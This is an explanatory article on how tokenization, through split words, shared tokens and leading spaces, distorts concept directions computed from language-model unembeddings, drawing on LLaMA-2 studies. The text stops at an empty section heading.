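# How tokenization affects concept directions computed from a language model's vocabulary

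## How a concept direction is computed from token vectors

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text. Tokens are strings from a fixed vocabulary, and each may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. The model stores a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token. The difference between two of these vectors is often meaningful. For example, the difference from "king" to "queen" points in roughly the same direction as the difference from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the modern interest in such regularities to work on recurrent neural networks in 2013. A concept direction is the direction that many such differences share, and researchers usually estimate it by averaging them. They use concept directions to measure what a model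 is about to express, and they add them to the model's internal state to change what it expresses.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) give the standard mathematical account in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They note that a model produces text "word by word (or token by token)", but treat every output as a word to keep the theory simple. A real vocabulary contains tokens, which match words only loosely.

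### How text becomes tokens

A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes it as a set of choices about how large the vocabulary is, which algorithm builds it from a sample of text, how to pre-split text into chunks such as words and numbers, and how to pick one segmentation of each chunk. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls byte-pair encoding the "de facto standard" algorithm. The main alternative, unigram tokenization, prunes a large vocabulary instead of building up a small one.

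Byte-pair encoding began in 1994 as a way to compress files. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, replaces the most frequent pair with one new symbol, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, so a new symbol d replaces it and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, so a new symbol e replaces it and the string becomes ede. This shortens the string from eight symbols to three and adds two entries to the vocabulary.

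Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted byte pair encoding to split words. They start from single characters plus a special mark for the end of a word, and they never merge across a word boundary. The only setting is the number of merges, and the final vocabulary size is that number plus the size of the initial alphabet. From a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the algorithm first joins "r" to the end-of-word mark, then builds "lo", then "low", then "er" with the end-of-word mark. It splits "lower", which is not in the dictionary, into "low" and the word-final "er". An "er" in the middle of a word would be a different symbol, so this early method already distinguished tokens by their place in a word. Later tokenizers mostly mark the start of a word instead, typically with a leading space.

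Many current tokenizers start from the 256 byte values instead of characters, so they can encode any string. Vocabularies have also grown, from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 to 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3, according to Schaeffer and Koyejo.

The merging procedure depends on how often strings occur, not on what they mean. With enough merges, most common words become single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces. Baptista and colleagues point out that two synonyms can therefore easily differ in their number of tokens. Spelling variants are also separate strings, so "king", "King" and " king" with a space in front each get their own vocabulary entry if each is frequent enough, and the vocabulary doesn't record that they are the same word.

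### Two vectors for every token

A language model has two large matrices, each with one row, or vector, per token. The model looks up a token's row in the embedding matrix whenever the token occurs in its input. It uses the rows of the unembedding matrix, often called the language-model head, to score candidates for the next token. Adding tokens therefore means adding rows. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) added Chinese tokens to LLaMA and lengthened both matrices from 32,000 rows to 49,953. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, each row has 4,096 numbers, so each matrix of 32,000 rows holds about 131 million. Some models, such as Gemma-2B, tie the two matrices together, so that a token has the same vector in both.

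Training sets the numbers in both tables. Any order the vectors have is a by-product of learning to predict text, and no training step explicitly places related words near each other.

Between the two tables sit the model's layers, which turn the whole preceding text x into one context vector, λ(x). Write γ(y) for the unembedding of token y. The model scores y by the dot product λ(x)·γ(y) and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax rule:

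P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Z(x), or P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)),

where Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. (Readers who go to the paper by Park and colleagues should know that they call λ(x) the "embedding" of the context. It is a different thing from the input embedding of a token.)

Now take two tokens, a and b, and ask how strongly the model prefers a. Two lines of algebra answer this:

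log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = [λ(x)·γ(a) − log Z(x)] − [λ(x)·γ(b) − log Z(x)]

= λ(x)·(γ(a) − γ(b)).

The log of the ratio of token a's probability to token b's equals the dot product of the context vector with a fixed vector, the difference of the two tokens' unembeddings. The normalising term cancels because it is the same for both tokens. If the dot product is 2, the model gives a about 7.4 times the probability of b; if it is zero, the two are equally likely. Researchers take differences of unembeddings because this difference, together with the context vector, determines the two tokens' relative probability.

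The result holds for any two single tokens, whatever distinguishes them. The vector γ("queen") − γ("king") reflects every circumstance in which one string is more likely than the other, including those that involve gender. The vector γ("Queen") − γ("king") reflects both gender and the start of a sentence, and subtraction cannot separate the two. The derivation also requires both words to have an unembedding, which a word of several tokens lacks.

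### Counterfactual pairs and their average

Park and colleagues define a concept as a factor of variation that can change in isolation. Formally, it is a hidden variable W that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two values and give each an order, such as male⇒female, so that the sign of a direction is meaningful. A counterfactual pair is a pair of outputs, Y(0) and Y(1), that differ only in the value of W, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". They also assume that the output determines the concept's value, so "king" always means male.

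A concept is said to have a linear representation in the unembedding space if there is one vector γ̄ such that every difference γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of it. The differences can therefore vary in length but not in direction. It follows from the log-odds formula that, for every pair, the log-odds of Y(1) over Y(0) equal α·λ(x)·γ̄, where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The English pair "king" and "queen" and the French pair "roi" and "reine" may have different values of α, but they share the same direction γ̄.

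In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use the training objective to partly explain why the differences line up. They work with a simplified model of language where each token corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts. They prove that the difference vectors for a concept are parallel, at least within the part of the space that the argument covers, if the learned log-odds for that concept don't depend on the other concepts. They also prove that, in a simplified subproblem with the context vectors held fixed, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers step by step) pushes the differences into alignment without that condition. Their proofs assume that tokens differing in exactly one concept always exist. In a real vocabulary, this could be even roughly true only if "starts with a capital" and "has a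 space in front" counted as concepts.

No real set of pairs is exactly parallel, so Park and colleagues estimate the direction by the mean difference. For n pairs,

γ̃ = (1/n) Σᵢ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))],

which they then rescale to length one. Averaging suppresses whatever is peculiar to a single pair. "Queen" is also a chess piece and a bee, and "actress" is neither, so these associations tend to wash out as the list grows.

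Comparing directions takes one more ingredient, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Training does not supply one: stretch all the unembeddings along some axis, shrink the context vectors to match, and every probability stays the same while the angles between unembeddings change. Park and colleagues therefore choose the rule by a principle. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", and a causal inner product is one under which the directions of such concepts are orthogonal. Assuming that a token drawn at random from the vocabulary carries no correlation between separable concepts, they derive a family of candidates and use the simplest:

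⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, with every token in the vocabulary counted once, so the measure depends on which tokens the vocabulary contains. The measure gives less weight to directions in which the unembeddings vary a lot and more weight to those in which they vary little. Whitening the vectors, which means multiplying each one by Cov(γ)⁻¹ᐟ², and then taking ordinary dot products gives the same values.

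### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tried the method on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They assembled 27 concepts: 22 from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of word pairs, four that pair words with their translations, and one that pairs common words with rarer synonyms. They got the pairs for eight of these concepts from ChatGPT-4. They dropped any pair in which either word was more than one token, which left only 641 pairs, with a median of 21 per concept.

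| Concept | Example pair | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|
| noun⇒plural | album, albums | 63 |
| English⇒French | April, avril | 46 |
| French⇒German | ami, Freund | 35 |
| lower⇒upper | always, Always | 34 |
| country⇒capital | Austria, Vienna | 15 |
| thing⇒part | bus, seats | 13 |
| male⇒female | actor, actress | 11 |
| pronoun⇒possessive | he, his | 4 |

The test checks whether each pair points along the direction that the others define. Because the lists are so short, a pair that helped to compute the direction would look aligned with it even if the pairs were unrelated. For example, eleven unrelated vectors of equal length each have a cosine of about 0.3 with their own average. The researchers therefore removed each pair in turn, computed the direction from the remaining pairs, and projected the removed pair onto it with the causal inner product. For comparison, they also projected the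 differences between 100,000 random pairs of words.

For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lay clearly further along the direction than the random pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs like "bus" and "seats". That failure is not very surprising, since it is unclear what change would turn a bus into its seats, or whether the same change would turn another object into one of its parts. The evidence is a set of histograms, with no numerical threshold for success.

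Two further experiments suggest that the directions play some role in the model's computation. In the first, the French⇒Spanish direction separated context vectors from French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the male⇒female direction did not. In the second, the researchers multiplied the male⇒female direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ to get a vector they could add to a context vector. They then added increasing amounts of it to the context vector for "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "Queen" at the smallest amount and to "queen" at every larger one. Across their test contexts, the probability of "queen" relative to "king" rose, while the probability of "King" relative to "king" stayed about the same.

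In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) later applied the same estimator and leave-one-out projection to three other models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. They used 28 contrasts between pairs of European languages and three concepts unrelated to language, again with single-token words only. Most of the directions were supported by this test. The male⇒female direction was clear, most language contrasts were less clear, and closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish gave a weaker signal that was still above the random baseline.

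Leaving a pair out when computing the direction prevents it from raising its own score, but doesn't remove the effect of an unintended difference that all the pairs share. Suppose the second word of every pair in a list were capitalized and the first were not. Capitalization would contribute to every difference vector, including that of the left-out pair, so the projection would be high. Comparing with random pairs would not reveal the problem, because their capitalization differences go both ways and average out. A high score shows that the pairs have something in common, but showing that this is the intended concept requires other evidence.

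### Where the hypothesis stands

The underlying claim, that models represent concepts as directions, is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They argue that the strong version, that every feature a model uses is a direction, has clear counterexamples, such as days of the week, which several models represent in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of supporting cases but is nearly impossible to falsify, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. They propose that any claim should specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data it applies to.

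By that standard, the result on LLaMA-2 is a reasonably well-posed claim about the final layer and particular word lists. The log-odds formula applies only at that layer, where the model takes the dot product of the context vector with the unembeddings. However, experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. They also give little weight to Park and colleagues' finding that most separable concepts are nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, because random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal too. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. This objection does not apply to the leave-one-out projections, which are well above the near-zero values expected by chance.

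The concept direction's dependence on data matters most for tokenization, because the word list defines the concept in practice, and each entry in that list is a token with a spelling.

### What the mean difference contains

Call the properties of a token's spelling and position its token form: whether it has a leading space, whether it starts with a capital, which script it uses, whether it begins a word or continues one. Suppose that each property adds its own fixed vector to the unembedding of every token that has it. The unembedding of a token is then

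γ(y) = m(y) + Σₖ fₖ(y) uₖ + e(y),

where m(y) is the part due to meaning, fₖ(y) is 1 if the token has form property k and 0 otherwise, uₖ is the direction of that property, and e(y) is whatever is left over. Subtract within each pair, average over the pairs, and the mean difference becomes

γ̃ = c + Σₖ δₖ uₖ + noise.

The vector c is the concept part, the average difference in meaning that the researcher wants to find. The number δₖ is the average mismatch in property k, which is the share of pairs in which only the second word has the property minus the share in which only the first word has it. It ranges from −1 to 1, and computing it requires only the word list and the tokenizer, not the model.

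In the table's French⇒German example, "ami" and "Freund" differ in capitalisation as well as language, because German capitalises nouns. If a fifth of the pairs on a list had this mismatch and none had the reverse, δ for capitals would be 0.2. If the capital direction were as long as the concept part and at right angles to it, the estimate would tilt about 11 degrees away from the concept. If every pair had the mismatch, the tilt would be 45 degrees, and capitalisation would contribute as much to the estimate as the change from French to German.

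If the leftovers of different pairs are independent, the noise in the mean is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so going from 11 pairs to 63 cuts it by more than half. But adding pairs does not change the mismatch term if the new pairs follow the same spelling patterns as the old ones. The mismatch term vanishes when the two words in each pair have the same form, or when mismatches in opposite directions cancel. For lower⇒upper, it should not vanish, because the concept is itself a difference in form.

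All of this assumes additivity. The results of Jiang and colleagues make it plausible that a property like capitalisation has a consistent direction, but additivity also requires the step to have the same length for every word. This should fail in some obvious cases. A capital turns "may" into a month and "turkey" into a country, while "always" and "Always" differ little except in their position in a sentence. When the effect of a form property depends on the word like this, uₖ is at best an average, and the deviations from it become part of the noise. If the pairs on a list share those deviations, they don't average out and instead become part of the estimated concept direction.

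## Words without a token of their own, and tokens that belong to many words

The mean difference requires one vector for each word on the list. In an appendix, Park and colleagues describe two reasons why some words don't have a vector of their own in LLaMA-2. The tokenizer splits some words, such as "princess", which becomes "prin" and "cess". Other words share their vector with unrelated words. For example, the French word "bas" (low) is also the first token of "basalt" and "basil". The researchers left out the split words. They wrote that the sharing of tokens "cannot be handled" and that it adds a lot of noise to their results.

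### Why a split word has no unembedding

To write "princess" after a text x, the model has to choose a token twice. It scores "prin" with the context vector λ(x). It then reads "prin", computes a new context vector λ(x, prin), and uses that to score "cess". The probability of the two tokens in a row is the product of the two probabilities, so

log P(prin, cess | x) = λ(x)·γ(prin) − log Z(x) + λ(x, prin)·γ(cess) − log Z(x, prin).

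Suppose "prince" is a single token. Its log probability is λ(x)·γ(prince) − log Z(x), and subtracting this from the line above leaves

λ(x)·(γ(prin) − γ(prince)) + λ(x, prin)·γ(cess) − log Z(x, prin).

For "king" and "queen", the comparison was one context vector multiplied by one fixed vector. For "prince" and "princess", it involves two context vectors, and one of the normalising terms doesn't cancel. The expression contains only one difference of unembeddings, between "prince" and a fragment of "princess", and that difference has little to do with gender. A researcher can still assign a vector to "princess", such as the vector of its first token or the average of its two token vectors, but the log-odds formula no longer justifies the choice.

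### Which pairs the filter removes

Dropping every pair that contains a split word affects some concepts much more than others. In the study of LLaMA-2, the six concepts that relate one form of a verb to another, such as "accept" and "accepted", kept 200 pairs between them, or about 33 each. The six concepts that make a new word by adding a prefix or suffix kept 62, or about ten each:

| Concept | Example pair | Pairs left |
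|---|---|---|
| adjective⇒un + adjective | able, unable | 5 |
| verb⇒verb + able | accept, acceptable | 6 |
| verb⇒verb + tion | compile, compilation | 8 |
| verb⇒verb + ment | agree, agreement | 11 |
| verb⇒verb + er | begin, beginner | 14 |
| adjective⇒adjective + ly | according, accordingly | 18 |

Male⇒female kept 11 pairs and noun⇒plural kept 63. If single pairs are equally noisy for every concept, the mean of five pairs is about 3.5 times as noisy as the mean of 63. The leave-one-out test for "un-" also computes each direction from only four pairs.

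Derived words suffer most because they are usually rarer than the words they come from, and byte-pair encoding leaves rare words in pieces.

*Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2025) reports counts for Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times the size of LLaMA-2's. The researchers used UniMorph, a database of word forms, to list the English words that can be built from a single-token base, then checked which of these are themselves single tokens.

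| Form | One token | Several tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 800 | 3,400 |
| Past tense | 600 | 2,900 |
| -ing form | 200 | 3,200 |
| Derived with -er | 12 | 2,600 |
| Derived with un- | 3 | 3,300 |
| Derived with re- | 3 | 1,800 |
| All derived words | 51 | 31,400 |

The count of 51 is probably too low, since Park and colleagues found 62 pairs with a derived word in LLaMA-2's much smaller vocabulary. The database or the matching rules may have missed some. But even if the true number were twenty times as high, the tokenizer would still split about 97% of these derived words, despite the fourfold increase in vocabulary.

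### How many words are single tokens

The share of a language that the filter keeps depends on whether one counts distinct words or words in running text. Reif and colleagues found 24,600 whole English words among the roughly 100,000 tokens of GPT-4's tokenizer. They counted only tokens with a leading space, because the others can also occur in the middle of a word. Another 16,700 or so tokens consist of a space and English letters but are names, code or fragments. Ignoring capitals reduces the 24,600 words to 17,700, and reducing forms like "walked" to their base leaves 14,300. About 98,000 other words can be built from those bases but take several tokens each.

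The same researchers put the English vocabularies of Llama 2 and Mistral at only 8,000 to 10,000 words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a similar collection of 8,933 single-token English words for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Park and colleagues had roughly this many English words to choose from for their lists.

Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) point out in *Frame Representation Hypothesis* that most words consist of several tokens. This holds for GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits about 80% of the roughly 123,000 English words that are tokens or can be built from them.

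Words are split less often in running text than in a list of distinct words, because a few thousand common words make up most of any text. According to *Tokka-Bench* (2026), English text averages 1.3 tokens per word with the tokenizer of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A split word has at least two tokens, so at most 30% of the words in that text can be split. However, a researcher who compiles pairs for a concept counts each word once, however rare, so counts of distinct words are a better guide to how many pairs will be lost.

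Fewer words have their own token in languages other than English. Reif and colleagues found so few whole words from other languages in the vocabularies of general-purpose models that they switched to models with dedicated tokenizers, using ALLaM for Arabic and EuroLLM for German, Russian and Spanish.

### Feminine forms lose their tokens more often

In many languages, the feminine word for an occupation is derived from the masculine one. The German "Medizinerin" (female doctor), for example, is "Mediziner" with a suffix. If tokenizers split the feminine forms more often than the masculine ones, the feminine word will more often be the reason the filter removes a pair from a gender list.

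Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, compared how masculine and feminine occupation names are tokenized in German, Spanish and Hebrew. They asked three native speakers of each language to translate 40 occupations into both forms and kept the pairs that at least two speakers proposed, which left 67 pairs for German, 54 for Hebrew and 45 for Spanish. They then counted the tokens in each form using the tokenizers of two translation systems, OpusMT and mBART50. In all three languages, the feminine forms tended to have more tokens. OpusMT's tokenizers kept only a small portion of the feminine forms as single tokens, and mBART50's kept almost none. The gap between masculine and feminine was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine often replaces an ending ("consejero", "consejera") instead of adding one.

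The likely cause is frequency, since the masculine forms of the German occupations occurred nearly ten times as often as the feminine ones in a sample of OpusMT's training text. Forms that go against a stereotype, such as the feminine form of a mostly male occupation, were also split into more tokens than forms that fit it, though the gap was smaller.

These are translation systems with unigram tokenizers, so the gap may be larger or smaller in a model like LLaMA-2. A larger vocabulary probably narrows it. *The Lou Dataset* (2024) rewrote German sentences in gender-fair language, which mostly uses longer or rarer forms, and found that models with larger vocabularies needed fewer extra tokens for the rewritten text. It did not compare masculine with feminine words directly.

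The pairs that pass the filter are therefore a biased sample. A feminine word has its own token only if it is common, so a filtered list of occupations will favour those in which the training text often mentions women. The resulting direction may describe "actor" and "actress" well but not the many rarer pairs that the filter removed.

Eluz and colleagues tried giving every feminine form its own token. They fine-tuned the translation systems' embeddings on sentences with equal numbers of men and women, both with and without adding the occupation words to the vocabulary. The balanced sentences accounted for most of the improvement. For German, the added tokens narrowed the accuracy gap between masculine and feminine forms only slightly further, and they lowered general translation quality by more than two points on BLEU, a standard 100-point scale. After controlling for word frequency, the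 researchers also found no significant link between the number of tokens in a word and how accurately its gender was translated. A word's being split is mostly a sign that it is rare, and giving it a new token does not add training examples that contain it.

Rarity also affects the pairs that remain. The second word of a pair is often less common than the first, as with "actress", "unable" and "beginner". If frequency has its own direction among the unembeddings, this mismatch adds to the mean difference, as a mismatch in capitals would. Park and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their frequent⇒infrequent direction, computed from pairs like "bad" and "terrible", had large ordinary inner products with the directions of many concepts that should be independent of frequency. These products were much smaller under the causal inner product, so the problem may be modest for comparisons that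 use it.

Some concepts cannot be represented by any list of single-token word pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give the example of truthfulness. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token in it makes it false. They instead compute directions from the model's internal activations on contrasting prompts, which removes the need for single-token words.

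### One vector for many words

A word that passes the filter can still have a vector that reflects other words. Park and colleagues list eleven English words whose tokens include the French words "bas" or "est", among them "baseline", "basin", "estuary" and "estrogen". "Est" can mean "east", but in French text it is far more often the verb "is". This also happens within English. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that LLaMA-2's tokenizer splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling".

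The size of the effect follows from basic probability. Let x be a text after which a new word must start. The next token is t exactly when the next word's token sequence starts with t. Different next words exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(t | x) = Σ P(w | x), summed over every word w whose first token is t.

For "bas", the sum includes "bas" itself, "basalt", "basil", "basin" and so on. (The equation assumes that the model never splits a word in a way that the tokenizer would not. Real models give such splits some probability.) Combined with the softmax rule, this becomes

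λ(x)·γ(t) = log Z(x) + log Σ P(w | x).

The score of "bas" must therefore be high wherever any of these words is likely. The vector γ(bas) must have a large dot product with the context vectors of French sentences about low ceilings and of English sentences about volcanic rock or pasta sauce.

An idealised case shows what kind of compromise this is. Imagine a second model with the same context vectors but a separate vector v(w) for every word. For the token model to give the same probabilities, γ(t) would have to satisfy

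λ(x)·γ(t) = log Σ exp(λ(x)·v(w))

in every context. The left side is linear in λ(x). The right side isn't, because it follows whichever word is most likely at the moment, so in general no single vector fits everywhere. Near any one context, the slope of the right side is

Σ P(w | t, x) v(w),

the average of the word vectors, weighted by each word's share of the token's probability. A trained γ(t) should thus resemble a blend of the vectors of all the words that start with t, with the most common ones counting most. The resemblance is only rough, since a real model also adjusts its context vectors to suit its tokens.

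Sharing a token does less harm when the words are related. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, notes that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "encodings" into "enc" and "odings", and that "encoders" and "encodification" also start with "enc". A blend of these words still relates to encoding, unlike a blend of "bas", "basil" and "basin", which have no common subject.

### What shared tokens do to a direction

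A model continuing an English recipe might give the token "bas" a probability of 2%, nearly all of it because of "basil", and give "low" 0.1%. The log-odds of "bas" over "low" would then be log 20, or about 3. If "low" and "bas" were used as an English⇒French pair to measure language, this would be strong evidence that the next word is French, even though the text and the likely next word are both English.

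Averaging over pairs removes part of this error. The meanings that leak into "bas" and "est" tend to cancel because basil and estuaries are unrelated. Nguyen and Leng raise a related objection, that the difference between "king" and "queen" could also represent the change from words starting with k to words starting with q, or from one playing card to the next. The objection is fair for a single pair but much weaker for a list, because other pairs, such as "actor" and "actress", show neither change.

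Other parts of the error are common to many pairs, so averaging doesn't remove them. The other words that affect the French tokens' vectors are mostly English. If a French token's vector is one-fifth English and its partner's is wholly English, the difference between them is one-fifth shorter but keeps its direction, so the remaining noise is larger relative to it. The French tokens may also be the beginnings of longer words more often than their English partners are, and this mismatch in token form would shift the direction of the estimate.

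Despite the damage, all the language directions in LLaMA-2 passed the leave-one-out test. The damage might help explain why Marinov and colleagues found most language contrasts less clear than male⇒female, though the vocabulary that related languages share would have a similar effect.

Shared tokens also make the output of steering experiments hard to interpret. Park and colleagues repeated their male⇒female test on "Long live the" with the text "The prince matured and eventually became the". The five most likely next tokens, in order, were:

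| Amount added | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | king, em, leader, r, King |
| 0.1 | king, em, r, leader, head |
| 0.2 | em, r, leader, king, queen |
| 0.3 | queen, em, r, leader, woman |
| 0.4 | queen, woman, lady, wife, em |

The researchers explain "r" and "em" as the first tokens of words like "ruler", "royal" and "emperor". The probability of each fragment includes that of every word it can start, so a single letter can outrank "king". At a steering strength of 0.2, the two most likely tokens are both fragments, and we can't tell from either whether the person is a man or a woman. After "em", the model could write "emperor" or, if the tokenizer splits it at the same place, "empress". This breaks the assumption that the output determines the value of the concept. One would have to let the model finish the word to find out what the steering did here.

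Some evidence also suggests that shared tokens affect how models treat words they read. Haslett gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 odd-one-out tasks in 12 European languages, and varied whether the tokens matched the words' grammatical suffixes. Mismatches systematically distorted all three models' answers. This result concerns the ends of words and the models' explicit judgments, so it supports the general point but is not evidence about unembeddings.

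### The next token decides where a word ends

The word "bas" and the beginning of "basalt" share a token because a leading-space tokenizer marks where words start but not where they end. The early scheme of Sennrich and colleagues marked the end, so it would have used different symbols for the two. With a leading-space tokenizer, the token " bas" marks the start of a new word, but whether that word is already complete depends on what comes next.

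Two groups worked out the consequences for word probabilities in 2024. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, prove that the usual method, multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens, is correct for tokenizers that mark the ends of words and wrong for those that mark the beginnings. Let B be the set of tokens that start a new word, together with the end of the text. The correct probability of a word w after the text x is

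P(w | x) = P(tokens of w | x) · P(B | x, w) / P(B | x).

The factor P(B | x, w) is the probability that the word ends there, and the denominator is the probability that the previous word had ended. In their example, the word "mark" follows the text "She saw the". The probability of the token " mark" also includes "marker", "marking" and "marked". If the token has a probability of 10%, the model assigns a 70% probability to a new word starting after it, and the previous word had certainly ended, then the word "mark" has a probability of 7%.

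Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, reached the same correction independently. They show that the uncorrected probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than one. Suppose a model is certain to write " mat" and then certain to continue with "ron". The usual method gives both "mat" and "matron" a probability of 1. It can also never rank "matron" above "mat", even in "I was a matron in France", where "matron" is clearly the better word. After "I was a mat", the word "in" gets too low a probability because some of the probability goes to "ron".

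In ordinary text, the correction usually changes little. Using corrected word probabilities to predict how long people take to read each word, Pimentel and Meister found small improvements, while Oh and Schuler found somewhat worse predictions, which they attributed to differences in the statistical models. Oh and Schuler expect the largest changes next to points where a space is unlikely, such as the end of a clause, where the model is likely to predict punctuation. If B leaves out commas and full stops, a word followed by a comma counts as unfinished.

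Applied to a counterfactual pair, the correction adds one term to the log-odds formula. The denominator is the same for both words and cancels, which leaves

log [P(word a | x) / P(word b | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(a) − γ(b)) + log [P(B | x, a) / P(B | x, b)].

When two words rarely begin other words, both stopping probabilities are close to one and the extra term is close to zero, so the difference of unembeddings describes both the words and the tokens. But suppose that, in the recipe, "bas" is a complete word 1% of the time and "low" 95% of the time. The extra term is then about −4.6, which changes the log-odds from 3 in favour of "bas" to about 1.6 in favour of "low", as it should be in an English text.

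The extra term depends on the context, so a researcher can't simply subtract it from γ(bas) to get a clean vector for the French word, but it does make the problem measurable. A researcher could compute the stopping probability of each word on a list over a range of texts and drop the words whose tokens usually continue into longer words. The texts should include the language of the other word in the pair, because "bas" would pass this test in French text alone. Park and colleagues used the same remedy for split words, and it has the same drawback of leaving fewer pairs. English⇒French has 46 pairs and could probably lose some, but the "un-" list has only five.

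## Tokens with and without a leading space

A leading space marks the start of a word, but it also gives many words two tokens, because " king" and "king" are different strings. The tokenizer uses " king" when the word follows a space and "king" everywhere else. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer uses one token for the first "to" in "to be or not to be" and another for the second (Land and Meister, 2026, *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*).

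A token without a leading space can start a text or a line, follow a quotation mark or an opening bracket, form part of a name in code, or continue a longer word. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) give the examples of "writing" in "handwriting" and "he" in "breathe" in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*. A token with a leading space never occurs inside a word, though it may begin a longer one, as " bas" begins " basalt". The vectors for " king" and "king" may therefore differ because of the space itself, or because "king" has other uses.

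In some vocabularies, a token can begin with a punctuation mark instead of a space. GPT-4's tokenizer can join one such character to the letters that follow it, which produces tokens such as "$PostalCodesNL". *Secret Tokens, Secret Trouble* lists this token among several odd ones that are likely to confuse OpenAI's models. If a vocabulary contains "(king" as well as "king" and " king", it has three tokens for the same word, each with its own vector.

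These near-duplicates make up a sizeable share of most vocabularies. Schäfer and colleagues calculated that merging tokens that differ only in a space would shrink LLaMA-2's vocabulary by 17%, GPT-4's by 19% and Claude 2.1's by 25%. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) counted both tokens in each pair and found that such tokens make up 22% to 32% of the Phi, Llama and Qwen vocabularies and 40% of Gemma's.

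The model learns a token's embedding from that token's occurrences, and the token with a leading space usually occurs more often than the one without. Hamilton and Mimno tokenized 16 gigabytes of mostly online text and found that the Llama, Gemma and Qwen tokenizers produced spaced tokens 2.5 to 2.7 times as often as unspaced ones. In Llama 3.1, " culture" is token number 7,829 and "culture" is number 70,905. Byte-pair encoding numbers tokens roughly in the order it creates them, so the spaced form was frequent enough to get its token much earlier.

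### What a script gets for "king"

Tokenizing the bare word "king" may produce the token with a leading space or the one without, depending on the tokenizer and its settings. GPT-2's tokenizer has an option to add a space, but it is off by default. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page shows that "Hello world" begins with token 15496 and " Hello world" with token 18435. Llama 3's tokenizer, which derives from GPT-4's, doesn't add a space either.

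LLaMA-2 uses SentencePiece, according to PyTorch's *Llama2Tokenizer* page, and SentencePiece normally adds a space before the text it tokenizes. This setting is on by default in SpeechBrain, a speech toolkit that also uses SentencePiece. The added space is easy to overlook because the tokenizer removes it when converting tokens back into text, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Someone who looks up the vector for "king" and prints the token sees "king", although the vector belongs to " king". The space is visible only in the token's stored form, "▁king".

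The same script therefore fetches spaced tokens from LLaMA-2 and unspaced ones from Llama 3, so comparing the two models also means comparing two token forms. Unless Marinov and colleagues set the spacing themselves, their Mistral directions came from spaced tokens and their Qwen and Llama directions from unspaced ones.

BERT-style models, an older family, avoid the problem because their tokenizers begin by stripping spaces. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of models that turn a text into a single vector, compared how well these vectors match human judgments of word similarity with and without spaces around the words. It reports no change for the BERT-based models. Adding spaces raised a Qwen model's score on one test by 0.21 and lowered an OpenAI model's score on another by 0.17. The paper suggests that the tokenizers explain the difference.

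A model can also perform worse when the default doesn't match its training data. In *Add "add_prefix_space": true*, tomaarsen proposed turning the option on for an Answer.AI model because its training text had a space before each word, while users who passed in separate words got tokens without the space. Hugging Face warns that turning the option on may hurt GPT-2, which was not trained with the added space. That warning is about running the model on text, so a researcher who only wants to look up the vector for " king" can safely type the space.

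Including the leading space also affects which words pass the single-token filter. In GPT-4's vocabulary, " together" is one token, but without the space the tokenizer splits the word into "to" and "gether", so the filter removes it. Land and Meister found 5,178 words that are a single token in one form and several in the other.

### A direction for the leading space

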